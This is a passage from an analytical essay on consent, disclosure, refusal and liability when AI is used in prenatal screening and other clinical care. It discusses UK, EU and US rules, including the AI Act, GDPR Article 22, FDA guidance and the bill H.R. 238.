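The way conditions are grouped can mislead. Parents may disagree about whether deafness is a serious condition, but whoever draws up the groups decides this before the woman sees the form. She also agrees to a category without knowing which disease the test might find, so her consent beforehand is less informed than consent to a test for Down's syndrome. A longer conversation after a positive result makes up for some of this, but by then she can no longer choose not to know the result.

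### Whether clinicians must disclose their use of AI

Many writers think that clinicians have a duty to tell patients when they use AI. A paper for a Council of Europe committee (2023) argues that respect for patients' autonomy means they should know when they are interacting with an AI system, particularly if it means less contact with a doctor. The philosopher Joshua Hatherley disagrees, and in *Are clinicians ethically obligated to disclose their use of medical machine learning systems to patients?* (2024) he rejects four arguments for this duty.

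Doctors do not tell patients the error rate of every laboratory analyser or mention that they checked a textbook. This weakens the argument that they should tell patients about AI because it can be biased or wrong. If a program is too unreliable to use without a warning, the hospital should probably not be using it.

Another argument for disclosing the use of AI appeals to materiality, the idea behind *Montgomery*. Patients say they care whether AI is involved, so its involvement must be material to their decision. But patients may care about many things that doctors need not disclose, such as a surgeon's religion. Anyone making this argument must therefore explain why AI is different, and the obvious explanation is risk, which leads back to the previous argument.

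The argument from autonomy is that software may contain values the patient does not share, which is a real problem. The violinist in the earlier example needed to know that the cancer program ranked treatments by survival, and she would have needed to know this even if a human committee had ranked them. A notice that "AI was used" would not have included that information.

The last argument is that patients have a right to refuse AI and cannot exercise that right unless they know that AI is involved. The argument holds if this right exists, so it depends on the case for a right to refuse.

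Hatherley adds that compulsory disclosure could harm patients by giving hospitals and manufacturers a way to avoid accountability. A hospital could answer a complaint about a missed heart defect by pointing to the disclosure the woman had signed, even though she had no way to judge the software.

His conclusion is persuasive for software whose output a clinician interprets, but much less so when nobody reviews the case. When AI alone has cleared a patient's mole, she may reasonably assume that a dermatologist looked at the photograph. If she knew otherwise, she might watch the mole more closely or ask for a second opinion. Her mistaken belief affects what she does next, unlike a mistaken belief about her surgeon's religion. A narrower duty seems defensible, requiring clinicians to tell patients about AI when patients would otherwise think that a person had made the judgement, and to answer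 truthfully whenever patients ask.

Eastern Eye's *Can rules built for stethoscopes and plasters keep up* reports a University of Edinburgh study in which patients could be less willing to reveal sensitive matters, such as past substance abuse, if they knew AI was processing the consultation. A doctor caring for a pregnant woman needs that kind of information. But the finding is also a reason to tell the woman about the AI, because a hospital that didn't would be getting information she might have chosen to withhold.

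### A right to refuse AI

In *The right to refuse diagnostics and treatment planning by artificial intelligence* (2020), Thomas Ploug and Søren Holm gave three kinds of reason why patients should be able to opt out. First, physicians help patients work out what they want and act on it, and AI may take over part of that role. Second, AI systems can be biased and opaque. Third, patients may have rational worries about how widespread use of AI will affect society, such as by leaving health services dependent on a few companies.

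The last reason is unusual because it doesn't depend on whether the software works for this patient. A woman could accept that a program reads scans better than her sonographer and still refuse it, much as someone might refuse to buy from a company whose conduct they dislike. People are allowed to refuse treatment for reasons that doctors think are bad, so it would be odd to demand better reasons from those who refuse software.

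One objection to letting women refuse the software is that their scans may be less accurate. Suppose 1% of fetuses have a heart defect, and sonographers detect 60% of the defects with software and 50% without it (these detection rates are invented). A woman who refuses the software raises her chance of having a baby with an undetected defect from 4 in 1,000 to 5 in 1,000. Many women would accept that increase and others would not, so the hospital should tell them the figure.

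A pregnant woman's refusal of the software differs from an adult's refusal of treatment for himself, because the baby would bear the consequences of a missed defect. But she may refuse the anomaly scan altogether, for any reason, and the chance of an undetected defect is then close to 10 in 1,000. It would therefore be strange to forbid her to refuse the software.

Refusing AI can also burden other people. In the King's College London trial, the median scan took about eight minutes longer without AI. In the skin clinics, 86% of patients agreed to an autonomous decision. If the same share of women accepted the software at a hospital that did 10,000 scans a year, the 14% who refused would add about 194 hours of sonographers' time to the roughly 1,900 hours needed if everyone accepted. The hospital could probably absorb that. If half the women refused, they would add almost 700 hours, and other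 patients would wait longer.

Much of the dispute arises because a right to "refuse" AI can mean either a right not to have AI analyse one's scan or a right to have a person do it instead. The first places little burden on others, but the second requires staff time, so a health service can limit it when staff are scarce. Without the second right, however, patients who refuse AI may have to go without care. Ploug and Holm later defended a right to a second opinion on an AI diagnosis, which would give patients a human judgement while software still did most of the analysis. The human alternative may also get worse as sonographers lose practice at scanning without software, and fewer patients would then have good reason to choose it.

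### The UK National Commission

In September 2026, the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare (2026) published its recommendations. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), which regulates medical devices in the UK, had set up the Commission a year earlier. MHRA's *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026) refers to a "new expectation to be informed" and a "proportionate approach" to keeping patients informed as AI becomes more common. This wording is weaker than the "right to know" that newspapers reported patients could gain when AI is involved in their care. The Commission also wants the public to be able to look up safety information about particular AI devices, including adverse incidents.

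The government has accepted the recommendations, according to MHRA's *What the National Commission's recommendations mean for you* (2026). *UK Regulation Of AI In Healthcare Will Move To Lifecycle Monitoring* (2026), a summary by the law firm Burges Salmon, says that none of the 44 recommendations changes the law immediately and that a detailed plan is due by spring 2027. Until then, a patient who discovers that her hospital used AI without telling her will have no new legal claim.

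A proportionate approach is sensible if it means telling women more when more depends on the software. A woman needs to know if a program will decide that her baby's heart is normal, but she doesn't need a leaflet about one that checks whether an image is blurred. "Proportionate" could also be used to justify saying very little, so the plan will have to define it.

The research report of the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare draws on a 2025 survey of 8,000 members of the public, who strongly preferred to be told when AI is used, especially if the risks were higher. In another survey, of 2,214 UK adults, removing human oversight made every use of AI less acceptable, and the drop was largest for high-risk clinical uses. The Commission also arranged discussions with 26 people from groups that such research often neglects: young people, unpaid carers and people with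 a learning disability. They wanted plain language, the chance to speak to a person, and a way to opt out where needed. They cared more about who would be accountable for harm than about how the software worked.

TechTarget's *How primary care can implement patient-centered AI policy* describes interviews in New York City and rural West Virginia in which patients also asked to be told about the use of AI, and to give consent, at several points in their care so that they would have time to ask questions.

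These answers may not predict what people do. Most of the 32 British studies that the Commission's researchers reviewed asked about imagined situations, and someone who objects to AI in a survey may accept it in a clinic. Accepting it there does not prove that they approve of it, because patients often agree to whatever the staff suggest, though some do refuse. Henrietta Hughes, a GP and the Commission's deputy chair, told reporters that some of her patients do not want to "talk to a robot", and Eastern Eye quotes her as saying that this is fine.

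### When consent is weakest

#### No clinician

In a rural clinic without a sonographer, a pregnant woman may have to choose between an AI estimate of her baby's age and no estimate. Having poor options does not make her consent invalid. A patient with only one treatment available can still accept it freely, provided nobody created the shortage to pressure her. The clinic should tell her that no one there can check the estimate, and where she can go if it seems wrong. Because she had no chance to choose a sonographer, managers should not take her agreement as evidence that she prefers software.

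#### Little time

A person who has collapsed cannot consent to a defibrillator, and doctors may treat that person without consent unless they know of a valid refusal. Prenatal decisions are rarely so urgent, but they can become rushed. The English standards that applied in Mordel's case required staff to give women information at least 24 hours before asking them to decide about screening. The Nottingham couple in 2017, however, had less than 24 hours to decide whether to end a pregnancy.

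Hospitals can ask some questions early, such as whether a woman would want a specialist appointment if software flagged her scan. But early answers can go out of date, and Jay held that what matters is whether the patient agrees just before the procedure. A standing instruction to book an appointment is easy to cancel, but a form signed at ten weeks is a poor basis for an invasive procedure at 16 weeks.

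#### An agent the patient does not know about

A woman with a higher-chance screening result might exchange messages with her hospital and then agree to amniocentesis. If she thought she was writing to a midwife but an AI agent wrote every reply, her consent is questionable even if the agent got all the facts right. She may have trusted the advice because she pictured someone who had sat with other frightened women. If she had known, she might have put her questions differently or asked to talk to a person. The hospital could prevent the problem by identifying the agent at the start and offering her the chance to talk to a person instead.

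Maya Rockeymoore Cummings, an adviser to an American patients' coalition, told a panel at Harvard Medical School that patients often have no idea AI is involved in their care. California now requires health providers to label clinical messages written by generative AI and to explain how to reach a person, unless a licensed clinician has read and reviewed the message. The rule is close to the narrower duty suggested above, but a clinician who skims hundreds of drafts could satisfy the exemption without giving patients much protection.

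The Harvard panel recommended that hospitals use AI unless patients opt out, instead of asking them to opt in. That seems reasonable for software that assists a clinician, because most patients will not object and a form for every program would teach them to sign without reading. It is harder to defend for decisions that no clinician reviews. Under an opt-out system, a hospital treats silence as agreement, which is the mistake the staff made in Mordel's case.

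### Counselling by computer before a test

If midwives have too little time to explain screening properly, a computer might do some of the explaining. The best evidence from pregnancy comes from ordinary interactive software, not a chatbot. *Effect of enhanced information, values clarification, and removal of financial barriers on use of prenatal genetic testing* (Kuppermann et al., 2014) reports a randomised trial of 710 pregnant women in the San Francisco area. Half the women used a program that explained the tests and helped them think about what mattered to them, and they could have any of the tests free of charge. The other half had their usual care.

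| | Program and free tests | Usual care |
|---|---|---|
| Had an invasive diagnostic test | 5.9% | 12.3% |
| Had no screening or diagnostic test | 25.6% | 20.4% |
| Correctly estimated the risk of miscarriage from amniocentesis | 73.8% | 59.0% |
| Average knowledge score, out of 15 | 9.4 | 8.6 |

Women who knew more and did not have to pay had fewer tests. This suggests that some women having usual care accepted tests they would have declined if they had understood them better, as critics of routine offers fear. But the improvement in knowledge was small, and even with the program about a quarter of the women misjudged the risk of miscarriage.

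The larger trials of chatbots for genetic counselling have taken place in cancer clinics. In the BRIDGE trial, Kaphingst and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned about 3,000 Americans with a family history of cancer to a chatbot or to standard appointments with a genetic counsellor. Similar shares of the two groups completed counselling and went on to have a genetic test. The chatbot followed a script, so the result does not show how well a language model would do.

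It also leaves open whether a chatbot can get informed consent for a prenatal test. A person can complete a conversation without understanding it, and a healthy person considering a cancer gene test can usually take months to decide, while a pregnant woman often has less time. The clinic trial of Google's AMIE excluded women with a known pregnancy, and most tests of language models in obstetrics have used examination questions. A useful trial would compare a chatbot with a midwife using the questionnaire by Marteau and colleagues, and count how often each noticed that a woman had misunderstood.

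A chatbot could do well on that second measure. It has time to ask every woman to explain the test in her own words, and it can do so in Polish. But a company that sells genetic tests might run the chatbot, and that company would lose money if better-informed women chose fewer tests, as they did in San Francisco.

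## Who is responsible when an automated decision is wrong

If a company's chatbot told a woman that amniocentesis could not cause a miscarriage, and she had the procedure and lost her pregnancy, people would ask who was responsible. "Responsible" could mean several things here. A person or program causes a harm if the harm would not have happened without them. Someone is answerable if others are entitled to demand an explanation from them and expect them to put things right. They are blameworthy if they did wrong without a good excuse, and liable if the law makes them pay.

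The person who causes an error may not be the one who is answerable, blameworthy or liable for it. In Norwich, a staff member caused wrong screening results by entering incorrect information, with no AI involved. The hospital was answerable for the errors and had to recheck its results. Whether the staff member was blameworthy depends on things like training and how easy the mistake was to make. The hospital would probably have been liable for any injury, because employers generally pay for their employees' negligence.

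A program can cause harm, but it cannot deserve blame or own money, so anyone who wants an apology or compensation has to seek it from a person or an organisation.

### The responsibility gap

The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that learning machines can cause harm for which nobody is responsible. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People are responsible for what a machine does only if they can predict and control it well enough.
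2. Neither the maker nor the user of a learning machine can predict and control it well enough.
3. So neither is responsible for what it does.

If a neural network labels a malformed heart normal, its engineers may find no faulty line of code to correct, whereas the programmer of Sheffield's PathLAN could find one. Matthias thought society must either give up such machines, which he considered unrealistic, or accept that the usual ways of assigning responsibility do not cover them.

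He was thinking mainly of machines that keep learning while people use them. Companies usually stop a medical network from learning before they sell it, so they can predict its error rate, though not its individual errors. In the earlier example of 100,000 scans, doctors using heart software would miss about 65 of 1,000 defects. A maker and a hospital that know this rate know that some families will be harmed.

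The usual reply to Matthias is therefore to look at the decisions people made before the error. They chose the training images, judged the evidence good enough and put the program into a clinic, and some of them profited from it. They controlled those decisions, so others can ask them to justify their choices. Making them pay compensation requires even less control. Employers pay for harm caused by negligent employees whose behaviour they could not predict, and many countries make manufacturers pay for injuries from defective products without proof that the manufacturer was careless.

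If the maker tested the program properly, the hospital checked it on its own patients and the sonographer took reasonable care, perhaps nobody deserves blame for a missed defect. But medicine has always had harms that were nobody's fault, such as a miscarriage after a skilfully performed amniocentesis. A bigger danger is that people will blame the wrong person. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls the human operator of an automated system a "moral crumple zone", because people tend to blame the operator for the system's failures even when the operator had little control over them.

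Responsibility can also be spread among so many people that no one takes it. Santangelo, De Angelis and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Gynecology and Obstetrics*, list clinicians, hospitals, software developers, device manufacturers and maintenance companies among those an injured patient might sue, and warn that each may assume another will catch the error. This problem predates machine learning. In Sheffield, the laboratory worker dismissed a correct warning because a colleague had tested the program.

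### A missed heart defect

Obstetrics accounted for 11% of clinical negligence claims in England in 2025/26 but 55% of their value, according to Santangelo and colleagues. They found little published evidence of lawsuits over AI in this field, so lawyers have to reason from general principles.

Suppose Clara has her anomaly scan at a hospital in England so that she can plan where to give birth. The software labels her baby's heart normal and the sonographer accepts this, but the two main arteries leaving the heart are swapped, a defect that can become life-threatening within hours of birth. Clara's son is born far from a heart surgeon and has brain damage by the time he reaches one.

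#### The sonographer

The family must show that the sonographer fell below the standard of a competent sonographer. She has a defence if a responsible body of sonographers would have done the same, unless a judge finds that practice illogical. If the saved images plainly show swapped arteries, she will struggle to justify accepting the software's result.

Widespread use of AI could weaken this standard. Santangelo and colleagues cite an experiment in which radiologists read mammograms with AI. Inexperienced readers scored about 80%, but under 20% when the AI suggested a wrong category. Even readers with long experience scored only 45.5% when the suggestion was wrong. If most sonographers also defer to software, the one who scanned Clara could argue that she did what competent sonographers do. A judge could reply that the product came with instructions for sonographers to interpret its output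 themselves.

The family must also show that her mistake caused the brain damage. English courts ask whether a proper scan would more likely than not have prevented it, and they generally award nothing for the loss of a smaller chance. If experts think birth near a heart surgeon would have given the boy a 60% chance of avoiding the damage, he can recover full compensation, but if they put the chance at 40%, he gets nothing.

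#### The hospital

An NHS hospital trust is liable for its sonographers' negligence, so the family would normally sue the trust rather than the sonographer. The trust can also be at fault itself, for example if it bought the software without testing it on its own scanners, or booked so many scans that nobody had time to look at the images properly. It may then be liable even if the sonographer did as well as anyone could.

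#### The maker

One missed heart defect does not prove that the software was defective. Under British product liability law, a product is defective if it is less safe than people are generally entitled to expect, and nobody is entitled to expect software that never misses a heart defect. The family would have a better case if the program missed far more defects than its maker had reported, or failed on a scanner that the maker listed as compatible. The statute dates from 1987, and it is uncertain whether software sold without a physical device counts as a "product" under it. The family could also try to prove that the maker was careless.

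Santangelo and colleagues explain that the EU's revised Product Liability Directive treats software as a product and lets courts order companies to disclose evidence. Courts can also presume that a product was defective, or that it caused the harm, if technical complexity makes either excessively difficult to prove. The directive covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. Each country's law still governs negligence claims against hospitals and clinicians.

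#### If the sonographer overruled a correct warning

Now suppose the software flagged the heart and the sonographer dismissed the warning. The table compares what the family would have to show in the two situations.

| Defendant | Software missed the defect and she accepted the result | Software flagged the defect and she dismissed the warning |
|---|---|---|
| Sonographer | A competent sonographer would have seen the defect | A competent sonographer would have investigated the warning |
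| Hospital | It is responsible for her negligence, or it chose, tested or staffed the system badly | It is responsible for her negligence, or it gave her no time or training to deal with warnings |
| Maker | The software was defective or its maker careless | Probably nothing to claim, unless a defect such as constant false alarms led staff to ignore it |

The family's case against the sonographer is now much stronger, because she had a specific reason to look again and a specialist scan would have carried no risk of miscarriage. Michael Bernstein and colleagues reported in 2025 that mock jurors were more likely to side with a patient when AI had found an abnormality that the radiologist missed than when no AI was used.

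Hindsight can make a sonographer's decision to dismiss an alarm look worse than it was. In the earlier example, only 24% of the software's alarms were correct, so dismissing one at random would usually be right. She would still need a reason that applied to the heart she was examining, such as a clearer view on a repeat scan. Santangelo and colleagues advise clinicians who disagree with an AI to check its inputs, examine the patient again, get a second opinion if there is time and record their reasons.

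If courts punish every mistaken override, sonographers will stop overriding the software. In that example, they would then send nearly 3,000 women with healthy fetuses to specialists for every 100,000 scans, and the hospital would lose much of the benefit of having a person check the software.

### Wrongful birth

Clara's son has an ordinary injury claim, because late treatment left him worse off. Parents bring a different claim, called wrongful birth, when they say they would have ended the pregnancy if they had received the right information. They argue that the error took away their choice and left them with costs, not that it caused the child's condition.

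A family can hardly argue both that the child would have been born near a surgeon and that they would have ended the pregnancy. Clara wanted the scan to plan the birth, so she would have no wrongful birth claim. Edyta Mordel, whose hospital recorded that she had declined screening, had one because the judge found she would probably have ended her pregnancy. Parents must also show a termination would have been lawful, which could be difficult if doctors found a repairable heart defect late in pregnancy.

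English courts do not award the cost of raising a healthy child, but they do award the extra costs of a disability. The UK Supreme Court limited these extra costs in *Khan v Meadows* (2021). A woman had asked her doctors whether she carried the gene for haemophilia, and a GP wrongly led her to believe she did not. Her son was born with haemophilia and autism, and she would have ended the pregnancy if she had known about the haemophilia. The court allowed £1.4 million for the costs of haemophilia, rather than £9 million for both conditions, because she had consulted the GP only about haemophilia.

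The same reasoning would probably apply to software that screens for heart defects. If a hospital negligently missed a heart defect and the child also had an unrelated form of autism, the parents could recover only the costs connected with the heart defect. Down's syndrome would be a harder case, because finding a heart defect often leads doctors to offer a chromosome test.

Statutes in several US states, including Utah, Minnesota, Missouri and Pennsylvania, prevent parents from suing on the basis that they would have had an abortion if not for a medical error. Utah's supreme court upheld that state's ban in 2002, in a case about a child with Down's syndrome. In 2000, France's highest civil court allowed a disabled child to claim compensation for being born, but parliament reversed this in 2002. French parents can still claim for their own distress after a serious error, but not for the lifelong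 costs of the disability, which are left to public support. English courts also reject claims by the child, known as wrongful life claims, because the courts would have to compare the child's life with never having existed.

Supporters of these bans argue that courts should not treat a child's birth as an injury. Critics answer that the bans protect careless professionals and may even protect a doctor who withholds a result to prevent an abortion. The bans also affect makers of screening software. In Utah, parents could not sue a company for wrongful birth if its program missed Down's syndrome, but the company could be liable if the program missed a heart defect and treatment came too late.

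### Three ways to assign the cost

Most prenatal ultrasound software is assistive, so a clinician signs the report and, along with their employer, is liable for a negligent reading. The maker of the autonomous eye test for diabetic patients accepts liability for the system's errors when clinics use it as intended. The American Medical Association has called for makers of autonomous systems to accept this liability. Doctronic, whose chatbot renews prescriptions in Utah, told Marketplace's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026) that it had a malpractice policy covering the AI.

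| Arrangement | Who the patient would look to first | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinician signs | The clinician and the employer | A person who knows the case is answerable | That person may have had no real chance to find the error |
| Maker accepts liability | The maker | The party that can fix the software pays for its failures | The promise may not cover misuse or poor images |
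| Insured company with a named physician | The company, its insurer and perhaps the physician | Money is available without a long search for a defendant | The physician may carry blame for a decision that only the software made |

A doctor who signs a prescription is normally responsible for problems with it. Michelle Mello, a health law professor at Stanford, told Marketplace that it was unclear whether the company behind an AI would have the same responsibility, mostly because nobody had asked the courts yet. If a prescription renewal also names a physician who never saw the case, a court might have to decide whether that physician was at fault, perhaps for supervising the programme badly. Having insurance does not settle who is responsible, since insurers normally pay only what the policyholder owes.

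Who pays compensation affects the maker's incentive to prevent errors. Suppose a program used in 100 hospitals causes five serious injuries a year, each costing £1 million in compensation, and its maker could prevent them by spending £2 million a year. A maker that pays the compensation has a good reason to fix the program. If the hospitals pay, each will face such a claim about once in 20 years and may never realise that the others have the same problem.

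AI makers will accept liability more readily for some tasks than others. If one in every 50,000 fetal heart scans led to a £5 million claim, the maker would have to charge £100 a scan to cover it. A claim over an undetected eye problem usually costs less, and next year's test may catch the problem in time. A hospital could reasonably ask why a company that calls its software safe enough to work alone will not pay when it fails. The reason may be the size of the claims more than the quality of the software.

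It seems fairest for the maker of an autonomous system to accept liability by default, because no clinician has reviewed the case. The hospital should still pay if it used the system on the wrong patients or ignored a known fault. With an assistive system, it is fair to hold the clinician liable only if they had the time, information and authority to disagree with it.

### What prescribing clinicians think

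LaRocco, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *The Clinician's Veto*, asked 136 American clinicians who can prescribe about AI that issues prescriptions without a doctor's review. Most worked for a single university hospital system. For patients without complex conditions, 23.5% supported letting AI renew low-risk drugs without a clinician's approval. For all new prescriptions and for renewals of high-risk drugs, support was 5% or less.

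Two thirds (67.4%) would not permit AI prescribing unless the system stopped and sent a case to a clinician whenever its confidence fell below a set level. Only 5.3% wanted the AI company to choose that level. The safeguard works only if the system's confidence is well calibrated, meaning that answers given with 90% confidence are right about 90% of the time.

Clinicians also wanted different information depending on why the AI was unsure. When several drugs were reasonable, 71.0% wanted to see the options side by side. When the AI had seen few similar patients, that share fell to 36.9%, and 46.9% wanted only the patient's data, with no recommendation.

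LaRocco and colleagues described four cases in which an AI prescribed a new drug and the patient had a serious reaction. In two, the AI acted without telling a clinician how confident it was. In the other two, it shared its confidence and asked for a review, and the clinician agreed with the prescription. The AI's confidence was either high or low. Participants rated the responsibility of the AI company, the regulator, the health system, the clinician and the patient from 0 to 5.

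On average, the clinicians assigned more responsibility to the three organisations than to the two individuals in all four cases. The difference was smallest when a clinician had approved a prescription for which the AI's confidence was low. Patients got the lowest ratings in every case, even though they had agreed to the use of AI, so these clinicians did not think a patient's consent shifts responsibility away from the people providing care.

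The patient's low score pulls down the individuals' average, which makes the comparison between organisations and individuals less informative than it looks. If a clinician scored 4, the patient 0 and each organisation 3, the organisations would average 3 and the individuals 2, even though the clinician had the highest score.

LaRocco and colleagues conclude that clinicians accept more liability when they can see how uncertain the AI is. Among cases that a clinician had approved, participants rated the clinician only 0.16 points more responsible when the AI had been unsure. The cases with and without a review differed in several ways, so the study cannot separate the effect of seeing the AI's confidence from the effect of having approved the prescription. Participants were also asked who was responsible, not what they would agree to pay for. In their comments, some objected to any liability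 for an AI's mistakes, and one thought clinicians who take it on should be paid for it.

### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act classifies most AI that counts as a medical device as high-risk. Article 14 requires makers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, watch for automation bias, disregard or reverse an output, and stop the system. Under Article 26, a hospital must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

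The Act requires oversight in proportion to the risk and the system's autonomy, which a hospital might be able to provide through live monitoring or bulk review. It does not require a person to approve every result, so it does not ban a program that clears normal scans by itself.

These duties do not yet apply to medical devices. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), adopted in July, sets their start date at 2 August 2028. Systems already on the market by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly, though makers and users of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A private clinic could therefore keep using an older, unchanged heart program without having to meet the Act's oversight duties. Until August 2028, the EU assesses AI medical devices under its medical device rules alone, according to Santangelo and colleagues.

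The arrangement may change again before 2028. Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* (2026) describes a pending European Commission proposal to make the medical device rules the main framework for these products.

The Act also requires hospitals to keep a high-risk system's automatic logs for at least six months. A hospital that kept only the minimum could delete the log of a 20-week scan about six weeks after the baby was due. Other laws may require hospitals to keep records longer, and they would be wise to do so anyway, since parents may not discover an error until after the birth. Santangelo and colleagues advise keeping details such as the software version, the data it received, its output and any override. Without these, it may be impossible to tell whether the software or the sonographer missed a defect.

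The AI Act does not itself provide compensation for patients. The European Commission proposed a separate directive on AI liability but withdrew it in October 2025.

### When a score is a decision

Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The article allows exceptions for contracts, decisions authorised by law and explicit consent, all with safeguards.

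The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) first interpreted this article in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. When she asked the agency for the data behind her score, it told her the score and described its method in general terms, but said the details were a trade secret. It also argued that it only supplied scores and that lenders made the decisions.

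The court disagreed. It held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to make a contract with the person. According to the German court that referred the case, a bank almost always refused a loan when the consumer's score was too low. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, the woman could not have obtained an explanation from the agency, and the bank generally would not have had the information to give her one.

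Suppose an EU country copied the English screening system, and a hospital there did not offer a woman the cell-free DNA test because her score fell just short of the cut-off. The hospital would rely on the score even more strictly than the banks did, since staff would follow the cut-off as a rule. The GDPR lists health among the personal aspects that profiling may predict, and losing access to a more accurate test could significantly affect her pregnancy.

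The comparison with SCHUFA is strong because staff who authorise a score without being free to offer the woman the next test have little influence on the outcome. There are still decent arguments against it. The court ruled on credit scores and did not discuss medical ones. A sonographer takes one of the measurements, laboratory staff authorise the report, and the woman chooses the test. Santangelo and colleagues note that a process may fall outside Article 22 if a clinician is meaningfully involved. The laboratory and hospital may also belong to the same organisation, in which case the woman would not face the gap in protection that worried the court.

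If Article 22 did apply, the health service would need more than its usual legal basis for handling medical data. The article requires suitable safeguards for automated decisions that use health data, and either explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest. A woman's agreement to a blood test would probably not count as explicit consent to an unreviewed decision about what happens next.

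She could also ask for meaningful information about how the score works, and the safeguards would let her contest the result and have a person review it. The reviewer would probably apply the same cut-off, but might find a wrongly copied measurement.

The AI Act might not cover the combined test, because a fixed formula may not meet its definition of AI, but Article 22 of the GDPR covers any automated processing. The SCHUFA ruling does not bind courts in England, where a separate data protection law also restricts automated decisions that use health data. The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* reports that EU governments have agreed a negotiating position on changes to the GDPR, but they cannot begin talks with the European Parliament until the Parliament has agreed its own.

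### The FDA's guidance and H.R. 238

In the United States, the FDA decides which medical software it regulates as a device. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), issued on 29 January, explains when software that advises clinicians escapes regulation. It must meet all of these conditions:

- It does not analyse medical images, signals from laboratory tests or patterns such as DNA sequences.
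- It works with medical information, such as a patient's symptoms or a finished test result.
- It supports a clinician's judgement and does not replace or direct it.
- It lets the clinician review the basis for its recommendation independently.

A program that looks for heart defects on an ultrasound scan therefore remains a regulated device, even if a sonographer checks every result. So does software that analyses DNA sequences to find genetic variants. The status of a calculator for the combined test is less clear, because it uses measurements of the fetus and the blood that have already been taken. The FDA does not intend to enforce its device rules against some programs that give a clinician a single risk figure, such as one that predicts heart disease from a patient's weight, smoking and blood results. If the calculator also determined which women got a further test, it would be directing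 care, and the exemption would probably not apply.

The FDA also excludes software for urgent decisions from the exemption, because a clinician would not have time to check its reasoning and would be more likely to defer to it. Software that makes recommendations to patients also counts as a device. The guidance is not binding, and it does not determine who is liable for an error. A product's instructions can still matter in court, since a maker whose software is cleared only as a reading aid will argue that the clinician should have checked its output.

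LaRocco and colleagues found that the FDA had not cleared any service that prescribes drugs autonomously. The *Healthy Technology Act of 2025* (H.R. 238), a bill in the U.S. Congress, would let AI qualify as a practitioner eligible to prescribe drugs if the state authorised it and the FDA approved, cleared or authorised it. David Schweikert, a Republican from Arizona, introduced the bill in January 2025.

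The bill does not specify who would compensate a patient harmed by an AI's prescription. A program legally classed as a practitioner would still have no money or insurance of its own, so the patient would have to sue the maker, the clinic or a supervising doctor. States could settle this when they authorise a system, for example by requiring the maker to accept liability and carry insurance.

H.R. 238 is not law. Modern Action, a website that tracks legislation, lists the bill's referral to the House Committee on Energy and Commerce as the latest action. The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 unless Congress passes it first.
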